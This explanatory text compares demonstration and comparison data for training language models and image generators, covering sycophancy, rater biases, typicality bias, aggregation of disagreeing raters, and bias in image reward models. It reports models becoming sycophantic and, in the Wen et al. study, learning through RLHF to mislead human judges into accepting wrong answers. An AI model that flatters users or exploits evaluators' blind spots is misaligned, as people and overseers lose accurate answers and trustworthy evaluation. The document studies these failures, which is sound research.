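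Before launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI decided to launch based on the users' approval. That approval was poor evidence because it came from the same kind of judgement that had helped to cause the sycophancy. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results for the individual changes, so we don't know how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

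### Confidence over accuracy

A judge who can't check a claim has to go by something else, such as tone. If two answers give the same date but one adds "probably", the one without it sounds more expert. Rewarding that answer teaches the model to drop "probably" even when the doubt is justified.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models answer in more and less assertive tones and asked crowd workers to mark the errors. Compared with expert annotators, the workers missed more factual errors when the tone was assertive. Overall quality ratings also underweighted factual accuracy. The researchers found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that the comparisons developers train on are biased against expressions of uncertainty.

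*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests the consequences most directly. People had between three and ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After RLHF, they judged the models' answers correct more often, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming tasks. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead people. An answer whose mistakes go unnoticed earns the same reward as a correct one and may be easier to produce.

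### The familiar answer and the loss of variety

Models often become repetitive after preference optimisation, telling the same few jokes to everyone who asks. Part of the reason may be that people find familiar wording easier to take in and so like it more. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and add it to the reward:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

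Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The reference model's probability stands in for how typical the text is. In pairs whose answers were equally correct, they estimated $\alpha$ at about 0.6. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum of RLHF gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

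If three jokes are equally funny, the last factor is the same for all of them. Without typicality bias, the exponent would be 1 and the jokes would keep their original shares whatever the value of $\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the most common joke takes over:

| | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| β = 1 | 60% | 26% | 14% |
| β = 0.2 | 87% | 11% | 2% |
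| β = 0.1 | 97% | 3% | 0.2% |

So a model can lose variety even among answers of equal quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues recovered some of this variety without retraining. They asked models for several answers along with their probabilities, which made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse in creative writing.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, measured the loss of diversity in summaries. They had each version of Llama 3.1 8B summarise the same text 16 times and scored how much the summaries differed in meaning, where zero means no difference. The score was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit summaries and 0.24 after DPO on human comparisons. But it was only 0.31 after SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries, so the choice of demonstrations also affects diversity a lot.

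The lowest scores, 0.07 to 0.08, came from training data in which a larger model had written every preferred answer. About 10% of the resulting summaries followed a template that began "The article discusses", the same rate as in the larger model's own summaries, compared with 0.2% of those written by people. People's preference for familiar text can't explain this repetition, since no person had judged the training pairs. The language model that scored the results didn't penalise it, because each summary was fine on its own. The repetition may hardly matter in news summaries, but it would in poems or advice.

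### Adding up people who disagree

Even judges with no bias can produce a misleading reward when the developer adds their choices together. Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer answer A and would each gain 1 point of satisfaction if the model gave A instead of B. The other 40% strongly prefer B and would each lose 3 points. If everyone votes for their own favourite, A wins 60% of comparisons, so Bradley–Terry scores it 0.41 higher. But the average effect of choosing A is

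$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-3) = -0.6$$

so people are better off on average with B. A model with a 50% chance of giving each answer before training would give A 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

The error comes from counting weak preferences the same as strong ones. Inconsistent judges would help, because their mistakes are the only evidence of how strongly they feel, and more careful judges make fewer of them. If each rater followed Bradley–Terry individually, the first group would choose A only 73% of the time, because a one-point difference is easy to get wrong, while the second group would choose B 95% of the time. A would then win 46% of comparisons, and B would come out 0.17 points ahead.

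Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they had. They prove that a reward model fitted to comparisons affected by hidden context ranks answers by the Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the alternatives.

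As a result, the highest-scoring answer can depend on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose we add an answer C to the example, and the 60% rank the answers A, B, C while the 40% rank them B, C, A. A still beats B 60% of the time, and everyone prefers B to C. On average, A beats B and C 60% of the time, while B beats A and C 70% of the time. B now has the highest score, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

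### Answers that nobody offers

The responses that people compare usually come from a model that has already learned from demonstrations, as OpenAI says of ChatGPT. Judges can only choose among those responses, so they rarely or never compare the kinds that the demonstrations left out.

Demonstrators might always advise someone who has quarrelled with a brother to talk to him frankly, and never suggest asking an older relative to mediate. Many judges might prefer the advice to seek mediation. If the fine-tuned model gives that advice once in 10,000 answers, a dataset of 30,000 pairs of answers about family quarrels will contain about six examples of it. A reward model can't learn much from six examples, and reinforcement learning can reward the advice only when the model gives it.

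Recruiting judges from more countries wouldn't solve this, since they would all see the same options. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. When two answers express nearly the same values, the choice between them can't show how the judges' values differ. The researchers got better results by prompting a model to write deliberately varied candidates, and they built the Community Alignment dataset this way. A developer can also add answers from other models or from people, though an answer that a person writes to widen the choice is very close to a demonstration.

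Comparisons therefore bring biases of their own, and in the usual procedure they also carry over the bias of the demonstrations, because they start from whatever the demonstrators thought to write.

### Biased AI judges

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models acting as judges favour longer answers, answers from models like themselves and whichever answer comes first. The last bias is easy to deal with by randomising the order. The preference for similar models is worse, because a model that learns from such a judge may drift towards the judge's style.

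The instructions given to judges can add another bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched some 3,600 values for 20 that would make a judge favour sycophantic answers, and found appealing ones such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed these values. Emphasising them led to three percentage points more inappropriate agreement, a modest effect given that they had chosen the values to produce it. Randomly chosen values shifted agreement in both directions.

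AI labels are also noisy. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a separate reward model to check four public preference datasets, including one labelled by GPT-4. The reward model agreed with the recorded choice in only 70–80% of pairs. This doesn't show whether the labels or the reward model were wrong, because the reward model has biases too and some answers were nearly identical. But removing doubtful and low-quality pairs helped. A selection from these four datasets and one about code trained better models than the best single dataset, and was 30% smaller.

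Xia and colleagues propose a correction that needs only a small number of human labels. People judge some of the pairs that the AI has judged, and the difference between the two sets of labels gives an estimate of the AI's error. Training then subtracts this estimate from the ordinary DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corrected}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{AI}}^{\text{all pairs}} - \left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{AI}}^{\text{checked pairs}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{human}}^{\text{checked pairs}}\right)$$

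If the answers in the checked pairs came from a different model, the method also reweights them to resemble the rest. The table shows how often another model preferred the trained model's output to a reference answer.

| | DPO on the mixed labels | With the correction | DPO on the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 40% of labels flipped | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, 40% of labels flipped | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
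| Dialogue, labels from a weak AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

In the first two rows, the researchers made the "biased" labels by flipping human judgements at random, which imitates bias poorly. If 90% of people prefer an answer, flipping 40% of the labels reduces its share of wins to 58%, which is still a majority. Random flips weaken the measured preference without favouring long or flattering answers, while a real bias can reverse it. The third row is more realistic, and there the correction closed about 60% of the gap. But in that test a stronger model both supplied the "human" labels and judged the results.

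The method has two limits that more data of the same kind wouldn't remove. It pulls AI judgements towards human ones, including any human preference for agreement and confidence. It also needs the checked pairs to cover the kinds of answers that matter, so it can't compensate for answers that nobody offered.

### Fairness constraints and recorded disagreement

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, try to stop a reward model from serving some groups better than others. They trained on PRISM, a set of comparisons that includes information about the people who made them. In one version of the method, the reward model has to predict people's choices with about the same average probability in every group. Let $q_i$ be this average for group $i$ and $\gamma_i$ the gap that the developer will tolerate. The reward model then minimises

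$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) + \sum_{i\geq 2} \lambda_i\big(|q_1 - q_i| - \gamma_i\big)$$

and training increases the penalty $\lambda_i$ for as long as the gap is too large.

Suppose the 60% and the 40% in the earlier example are two such groups. If the reward model gives A a probability $p$ of winning, it predicts the first group's choices with probability $p$ and the second group's with probability $1-p$. If no gap is allowed between the two, $p$ must be 50%, which removes A's lead of 0.41 points. B doesn't gain a lead, because the constraint doesn't depend on how strongly people feel.

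The researchers tested three versions of the constraint on BBQ, a test of stereotypes. Its ambiguous questions don't give enough information to say which of two people did something, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A bias score of zero means that the model's errors don't lean towards the stereotype. These are the results for whichever version left the least bias:

| | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
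|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 9.0 | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.4 | 8.0 | 59.0% | 58.9% |

Bias fell in all three models with almost no loss of accuracy. But the "before" figures come from the original language model, not from one using an ordinary reward model fitted to the same comparisons, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the constraint. The models are small, and the reward model only chose among the listed answers and wasn't used to train the language model. Choi and colleagues prove that fairness carries over to a trained model, up to a small error, but they didn't measure this on BBQ. The constraint also does nothing about a prejudice that every group shares, since a reward model can reproduce it equally well for all of them.

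A simpler remedy is to keep the raters' disagreement in the data. In the 60/40 example, a majority vote would record A as the winner every time, and the fitted gap between A and B would grow without limit. Using the individual choices keeps the gap at 0.41. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, the 2025 study with 1,095 raters, reports that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting, and that five-point ratings reduced it about 22% more than yes-or-no ratings. The extra steps may record some of the strength of feeling that a simple choice leaves out.

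Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide spread is a sign that raters disagree or were following different instructions. A developer can then steer the model away from answers that some raters would score very low. In their experiment, this made a model less likely to comply with prompts designed to get around its safety training.

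In the 60/40 example, such a method might well favour B. But comparing the figures of 1 and 3 points is valid only if satisfaction means the same thing to everyone, which no dataset can confirm. People asked how strongly they feel also have a reason to exaggerate if they learn that strong opinions count for more.

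## Beauty and fairness in image generators

Beautiful images are hard to make on request, but anyone can choose between two pictures, and billions of existing photographs could serve as examples. Researchers have therefore tried both demonstrations and comparisons on image generators, sometimes on the same model.

Many of these generators are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the model has to predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. SFT continues this training on better pictures, with the same loss as in pretraining:

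$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,w(t)\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction of that noise, $x_t$ is the picture at noise level $t$, $c$ is the caption and $w(t)$ sets how much each noise level counts. The probability that a diffusion model gives to a picture is hard to compute, but lowering this error on a picture roughly amounts to making similar pictures more probable.

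### Two thousand photographs

The best-known success for curated examples is Emu, an image generator from Meta. Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) pretrained it on 1.1 billion captioned pictures and then fine-tuned it on 2,000 curated ones. They suspected that the pretrained model could already make beautiful images, but not reliably, which is the superficial alignment hypothesis applied to pictures.

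They selected the 2,000 photographs in stages:

| Stage | Pictures left |
|---|---|
| Initial pool | Billions |
| Automatic filters for offensive content, low aesthetic scores, overlaid text and poor captions | A few hundred million |
| Automatic filters for size, shape, subject and signals such as the number of likes | 200,000 |
| Generalist annotators, who removed mediocre pictures | 20,000 |
| Specialist annotators, who kept only the best | 2,000 |

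The specialists understood the principles of photography and worked from written rules. They looked for good composition, light from an angle, vivid colours, strong contrast and a background that was uncluttered but not dull. They avoided unflattering angles and pictures dominated by one colour, which would have excluded many famous black-and-white photographs. They also judged whether each picture told a compelling story and was among the best they had ever seen of its subject. The team then wrote captions for the pictures that passed.

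These demonstrations already reflected a good deal of human judgment. Specialists saw only photographs that had done well on measures such as aesthetic scores, which usually come from models fitted to people's ratings, and likes, which are a kind of vote.

To test the result, Dai and colleagues showed people pairs of pictures that the model had made from the same prompt, one before fine-tuning and one after. Five people judged which picture in each pair looked better, without seeing the prompt, and three judged which one matched the prompt better. Some comparisons were ties.

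| | Looks better: after | Looks better: before | Matches better: after | Matches better: before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 standard test prompts | 82.9% | 15.4% | 36.7% | 21.0% |
| 2,100 prompts based on real use | 91.2% | 7.9% | 47.9% | 18.5% |

The images may have matched their prompts better because people wrote the new captions carefully, while the pretraining captions were often poor. Sketches and cartoons also looked better, although the written rules were for photographs.

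Most of the gain came from very few photographs. Before fine-tuning, the model beat SDXL, then a leading open image generator, in 24.8% of comparisons. After fine-tuning on 100 photographs chosen at random from the 2,000, it won 60.3%. With 1,000 it won 63.2%, and with all 2,000 it won 67.0%.

The photographs may not be the only cause of that first jump. During fine-tuning, Dai and colleagues also raised a noise setting from 0.02 to 0.1. They say this setting helps the model make high-contrast pictures, which look more attractive. They don't report a test that separates the two changes. They had to stop training while the loss was still falling, because longer training on so few pictures made the model worse at drawing other things. At their limit of 15,000 steps, with 64 pictures per step, the model would have seen each photograph about 480 times.

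Dai and colleagues concede that their standard is subjective and depends on culture. In the comparisons, the people who judged the pictures mostly liked what the specialists liked. If both groups shared a taste that other people don't have, the comparisons would not reveal it.

### When scores and people disagree

In *Fine-T2I*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) released more than six million captioned pictures for fine-tuning, about 3,000 times as many as Emu's specialists chose. They estimate that a high-quality licensed photograph often costs $10 or more. At $10 each, six million photographs would cost $60 million, compared with $20,000 for a set of 2,000 like Emu's. So they generated almost all the pictures with two strong open models and took only 168,000 from websites where photographers share their work.

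There were too many pictures for a team of specialists to look through, so much of the selection depended on an aesthetic predictor, a model that scores pictures for beauty. For the generated pictures, Ma and colleagues made up to three candidates per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one only if it scored above 5.5. Another model then checked for mistakes such as extra fingers, misspelt words or missing objects.

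Ma and colleagues used the aesthetic predictor but didn't fully trust it. They show two rows of pictures where the top row scores higher, but people may prefer the bottom row because it looks more natural. They explain this partly by a change in taste from the highly stylised pictures that people often thought were best a few years ago to coherent, realistic ones that resemble photographs. A predictor fitted to older ratings would still score stylised pictures higher. A single number can also miss the subtle choices of lighting and composition that professional photographers care about.

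Ma and colleagues therefore say they trust the photographers' taste for the real photographs. But they also discarded every photograph that the predictor scored below 6.5, even if the photographer thought it was good.

Fine-tuning on this dataset improved two older generators. When volunteers compared LlamaGen's pictures from before and after fine-tuning, they preferred the later ones 80.7% of the time for visual quality and 65.3% for matching the prompt. Ma and colleagues chose these generators because neither had had much training of this kind, so a newer model would probably gain less.

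They also fine-tuned LlamaGen on two rival datasets. One gave a lower training loss than either Fine-T2I or the other rival, but people preferred the pictures from the model trained on Fine-T2I. The pictures in the rival dataset with the lowest loss were easy to imitate because they were simple, with little background or detail. A low training loss therefore doesn't reliably show that the training examples are good.

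### Who did the choosing

Comparisons of images were at first a by-product of ordinary use. On a public chat server for Stable Diffusion, a family of open image generators, users typed a prompt, received several pictures and sent their favourite back for refinement. For *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) collected 25,205 of these choices from 2,659 users and fine-tuned CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, to predict which picture the user would pick. They called the result the Human Preference Score.

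It picked the user's favourite 43.5% of the time, compared with 26.1% for random guessing and 42.0% for people doing the same task. So people are not very good at guessing which picture a stranger will like, even when they know what the stranger asked for.

To improve Stable Diffusion, Wu and colleagues used the score to sort generated pictures into good and bad. They fine-tuned the generator on both, adding the words "Weird image" before the captions of the bad ones, and then steered it away from that phrase when it made new pictures. For 72 of 100 prompts, most of the five participants preferred the new model's picture. This was SFT with examples of what to avoid, so the two methods can overlap. Wu and colleagues warn that the choices represent the taste of a small part of the world, and that experienced users wrote many of the prompts.

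For the second version, *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 contractors, 32 women and 25 men, all but seven of them in the age groups up to 35. Fifty ranked pictures for 20 yuan an hour, and seven checked their work for 25. One of the paper's tables lists them as experts, but the text describes them as average annotators with no special training in art. Emu's final judges, by contrast, were chosen for their knowledge of art.

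The contractors' rankings produced 798,090 comparisons, about 14,000 per contractor. Only one person ranked each group of pictures in the training data. Raters had instructions to consider both "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", and to favour an attractive picture over a distorted or blurry one even if the second matched the prompt better. Some of the raters' apparent taste therefore comes from the developer's instructions, as with the contractors who worked on InstructGPT.

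Two contractors agreed on 78.1% of image pairs on average, but on only 65.2% when the images came from two similar versions of Stable Diffusion. The new score predicted people's choices 83.3% of the time, more often than two contractors agreed. Wu and colleagues explain that the score learns the average preference of many raters. It may therefore predict the average well but still be a bad guide to what any one user finds beautiful.

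### Training on the pairs

DPO doesn't work directly on diffusion models, because it needs the probability of each output. Wallace, Dang and colleagues solved this problem in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and their method became known as Diffusion-DPO. As Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InPO*, explain, it spreads the reward over all the steps that turn noise into a picture. In practice, the noise-prediction error takes the place of the probability. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the trained model's error on a picture minus the reference model's error on it. For a preferred picture $x_w$ and a rejected one $x_l$, the loss is

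$$-\log \sigma\big(-\beta\, w(t)\,[\Delta(x_w) - \Delta(x_l)]\big)$$

The loss falls when the model gets better at removing noise from the preferred picture, or worse at removing it from the rejected one.

The standard training data is Pick-a-Pic, which comes from a web application where anonymous visitors type prompts and choose between pictures. Lu and colleagues had 851,293 pairs left after removing those without a clear preference, which is too many for anyone to look through carefully. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier investigation that found child sexual abuse material in the Pick-a-Pic dataset.

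Pick-a-Pic also allows a fairly direct comparison with SFT, since a developer can discard the losing pictures and fine-tune on the winners. According to *SUDO* (2025), SFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised a score for how well pictures matched their prompts by 1.17 points, while DPO raised it by 0.61. But on SDXL, a stronger model, SFT made the pictures substantially worse. Wallace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023.

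The likely reason is that the winning pictures came from a variant of Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from SDXL itself. Most were better than what Stable Diffusion 1.5 could make, but not clearly better than SDXL's usual output. A picture can win its comparison and still be a poor example for a strong model to copy. Llama models had the same problem with text after SFT on preferred answers from weaker models. Emu avoided it because its specialists chose photographs that were much better than the model's own pictures.

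An earlier experiment had a similar result. *DPOK* (2023) compared SFT with reinforcement learning, one prompt at a time, using 20,000 of the generator's own pictures for each method. Both methods made pictures match the prompt better, but the SFT model's pictures had lower aesthetic scores than those from reinforcement learning, and sometimes lower than the original model's.

Most of these results were measured with automatic scores. Several of those scores come from models fitted to human comparisons, which may give an advantage to methods that also learn from comparisons. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) used human judges to test generators with two and eight billion parameters trained with Diffusion-DPO. The trained models' pictures were generally more attractive and had better spelling, though the test used only 128 prompts.

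Since then, researchers have mostly tried to get better results from less data and computation. Lu and colleagues trained SDXL for only 400 steps, and human judges preferred its pictures to those from Diffusion-DPO. *SUDO* describes a self-supervised version, which does not need people to label the pairs. *Di3PO* (2026) uses 300 pairs aimed at one fault, badly drawn text, so a comparison set can now be smaller than Emu's set of examples. Developers of leading generators combine the two kinds of data. Ma and colleagues describe developers who fine-tune on beautiful pictures, train on human preferences and then repeat both steps, partly to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward.

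### The doctor in the picture

A single picture of a male doctor, like a single story about a male surgeon, can't be unfair, so comparing two pictures is a poor way to teach an image generator fairness.

Suppose a generator shows a man in 60% of its pictures of "a doctor". Raters see one picture of a man and one of a woman, equally good, and pick the man in 55% of pairs. Under Bradley–Terry, the man's picture scores log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20 points, higher. The formula for the optimum of RLHF multiplies the original odds by the exponential of this gap divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of a man become

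$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times e^{0.2007/0.1} = 1.5 \times 7.44 = 11.2$$

so about 92% of the doctors are men. A preference that hardly shows in any single choice has almost removed women from the results. Nobody needs to have intended this. Typicality bias alone could make raters favour the more familiar picture of a doctor.

Better raters can't easily repair the damage, as the calculation shows for other rates:

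| Raters pick the man in | Men at β = 1 | Men at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of pairs | 65% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 49% | 59% | 50% |
| 45% | 55% | 17% |

Perfectly impartial raters leave the generator at 60% men, because their choices reward images of men and women equally. To reach an even split at $\beta = 0.1$, raters would have to pick the woman in almost exactly 51% of pairs, which is more precise than any developer could ensure. If they picked her in 55%, the generator would show far too few men.

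If raters compared images of men only with other images of men, and images of women only with other images of women, they could reward better light or sharper detail without choosing a gender. But the reward model could still score either group higher, depending on what it had learned before, because these comparisons would provide no information about how men's scores should relate to women's.

### Balancing the set

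A curated set can deal with this more simply. If half of the example doctors are women, a model at the SFT optimum produces women in half of its pictures of doctors. The developer decides the proportion when choosing the examples, and anyone with access to the set can check it by counting.

Small sets are not automatically balanced, however. Suppose 10 of 2,000 photographs show doctors, and the curators pick them for beauty alone from a pool in which 60% of doctors are men. There is a 38% chance that at least seven of the ten will show men. The curators therefore have to track who is shown as they choose, and a small set limits how much they can balance. Fifteen occupations, two genders and four racial groups make 120 combinations. Even if all 2,000 photographs were used to cover them, each combination would get only about 17, and there would be none left for food, animals or landscapes.

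Later training may also undo the balance. If the generator starts at 50% men and then learns from the raters who pick the man 55% of the time, it ends up at 88% men with $\beta = 0.1$.

In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023), Shen, Du and colleagues more directly trained the generator to match a target distribution. The generator makes a batch of pictures for one prompt, and a classifier estimates the gender and race of each face. If six of ten doctors look like men and the target is five, the method finds the pictures that would need the least change to reach the target and trains the generator toward that change. Because the loss depends on the whole batch, it can capture a preference about proportions, which a comparison of two pictures cannot.

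This method reduced gender and racial bias in images of occupations, and it can also target unequal shares of each group. In one test, the researchers aimed for 75% young and 25% old people while balancing gender and race. But somebody has to choose the target, and the classifier has to sort faces into a few categories that don't fit everyone.

The right mix of people also depends on the prompt, and a balanced set of doctor images doesn't teach a model which prompts shouldn't get a balanced mix. In February 2024, Google temporarily stopped Gemini from generating images of people after it drew Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range made no sense.

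### What the reward models favour

The doctor example assumes a bias of 55%. Abdel Magid and colleagues measured bias in real image reward models, including the Human Preference Score, PickScore (trained on Pick-a-Pic) and ImageReward (trained on human rankings).

Researchers started with random noise that a generator would turn into, for example, an Asian woman when the prompt was only "a photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the noise in 100 small steps, each meant to raise the reward model's score, and checked the race of the person in the final picture. Pictures that started with a White person nearly always still showed one. Among those that started with a person of another race, 89.2% ended up showing a White person with the Human Preference Score and 76.1% with ImageReward. The figure was 36.2% with ordinary CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches its text and has not been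 trained on preferences.

The difference between 89% and 36% is not a clean measure of what human comparisons added, because the experiment gave the reward models different weights and the models differ in other ways. The CLIP result suggests that some of the bias was there before any rater made a choice. The raters probably contributed too, since Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an analysis that found racial and gender preferences in the comparisons behind the Human Preference Score and PickScore.

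A second test used sets of nearly matching pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. The Human Preference Score and ImageReward ranked White people highest, even when the prompt was unflattering, such as "dishonest". A racist model that scored how well a face fitted the description would probably reverse its ranking for insults. These two models seem instead to rate a picture as better when it shows a White person.

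Men's faces also generally scored higher for jobs that mostly men do in the United States, and women's faces for jobs that mostly women do. However, men's faces still scored higher for a substantial number of jobs with a female majority, while women's faces did not score higher for jobs with a male majority.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Abdel Magid and colleagues changed the starting noise and left the generator's parameters alone, so they did not test fine-tuning. They used small, fast generators and classified each face by the group it most resembled according to a version of CLIP. A generator trained with a strong penalty for straying from the original model might drift much less. Still, the drift is in the direction the doctor example predicts when the same small advantage applies to every picture.

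### A narrower idea of beauty

Reward models can also change how members of a group look. In the same experiments, raising the pictures' PickScore increased the share that a classifier flagged as sexual. The average increase was 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The prompts were ordinary, such as a woman eating pizza or holding a book. In some cases, clothes disappeared as the score rose.

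Visitors to a website may well choose such pictures when they compare two side by side, and each choice reflects a real preference. But a person who wants an illustration for a school textbook has a different preference, and the reward model can't distinguish the two if the prompt is the same. Hidden context of this kind also causes errors in reward models for text.

Curated photographs can narrow the idea of beauty in another way. Emu's specialists rejected unflattering angles, a judgement that depends on some idea of what a face should look like. If the specialists each preferred slim young people in portraits, the set would teach that beauty means being slim and young, even if every photograph met the written rules. PALMS had a written position against a single standard of beauty, while Emu's rules, as Dai and colleagues summarise them, cover light, colour and composition but not the variety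 of people in the pictures.

Finished image generators show a narrow range of beauty. In *What AI thinks a beautiful woman looks like* (2024), Tiku and Chen of the Washington Post asked Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion for pictures of beautiful women. All the women were thin, about 9% had dark skin and 2% showed visible signs of age. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2025), in *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, found that image generators also link attractive faces to unrelated positive traits such as intelligence and trustworthiness.

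Both studies looked at finished systems, whose makers disclose little about their data. The narrowness could come from the photographs used in pretraining, the curated examples, the comparisons or all three. To separate their effects, a developer would have to ask for the same portraits after each stage of training and count who appears.

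## Which kind of data decides how the finished model behaves

Researchers have measured the same behaviour in language models after each stage of training, a test that is missing for image generators. They have also fixed the total amount of data and varied the share of demonstrations. The results appear to conflict, because extra comparisons usually raise task scores more than extra demonstrations do, but a model's opinions and safety seem to depend mostly on supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

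### Splitting a fixed budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, the study that collected prices for human data, Raghavendra and colleagues made more than 1,000 training runs to find the best way to divide a fixed number of examples between demonstrations and comparisons. The four tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, with demonstrations making up all, three-quarters, half, a quarter or none. The researchers used the demonstrations for SFT and then the comparisons for DPO. For example, when demonstrations made up a quarter of a 10,000-example budget, a model learned from 2,500 demonstrations and then from 7,500 comparisons.

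With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. LIMA's thousand answers are right at this boundary, so the result gives some support to small curated sets. With more examples, a higher proportion of comparisons gave better results. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with 75%.

Diminishing returns explain part of this. If accuracy follows a power law with $b = 5$, doubling the demonstrations from 2,500 to 5,000 multiplies accuracy by only 1.15, and it isn't hard for 2,500 comparisons to add more. In mathematics, though, even the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

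All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the researchers trained a separate one for each task, so the results apply to improving a single skill. They used only methods that learn from a fixed dataset, without a reward model or new answers from the model being trained. Supporters consider these two of the main advantages of comparisons, so the study may underrate comparisons. GPT-4o judged the summaries and the helpful answers, so any biases it has could have affected those results.

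### Starting without demonstrations

Training on comparisons alone worked poorly. When Raghavendra and colleagues applied DPO directly to pretrained models, the smaller ones hardly improved on any task. The larger ones eventually got better at summarising and following instructions, but only a little better at mathematics.

The researchers call this a cold-start problem, and a few demonstrations were enough to fix it. They used none, 100 or 1,000 of a total of 10,000 examples for SFT before DPO. Using less than a tenth of the examples for SFT improved results on school mathematics by 15–20%.

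The researchers read 50 of the answers to see what had changed. The pretrained model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when its instructions told it to reason step by step in a set format. Direct preference optimization (DPO) alone produced some reasoning but not the format. After supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 demonstrations, the model was already using the format before DPO began.

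DPO's penalty for straying from the reference model can't easily be the whole explanation, although Raghavendra and colleagues blame it and lowering $\beta$ did help slightly. In the formula for the optimum, a one-point lead in reward at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of an answer by about 22,000. A worked solution that the pretrained model gives one time in a thousand would then appear 96% of the time.

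Real training doesn't reach that optimum, and DPO's loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser. Suppose training leaves the probability of the preferred solution unchanged and divides the probability of the rejected one by $e^{30}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to

$$-\log \sigma(0.1 \times 30) = 0.05$$

although the model is no more likely to write the preferred solution than before. SFT has no such loophole, because its loss falls only when the demonstration itself becomes more probable.

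The cold start doesn't always occur. Raghavendra and colleagues point out that developers of recent reasoning models have improved a pretrained model using reinforcement learning without SFT. In those cases, the model writes its own attempts at problems with checkable answers, and training makes any good solution it happens to find more likely.

### Tracking opinions through training

A model's mathematics score is little help in predicting whether it will take sides on abortion. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions from the pretrained version to the end of preference optimisation. They used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, the death penalty and climate action. They adapted the questions from ones that people in 75 countries had asked chatbots.

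Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities. If $v(T)_s$ is the average for stance $s$ on topic $T$, the drift is simply

$$M_s = v_{\text{after}}(T)_s - v_{\text{before}}(T)_s$$

Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92% of them. The measure is still rough, because someone who opposes immigration because of wages gets the same label as someone who dislikes foreigners.

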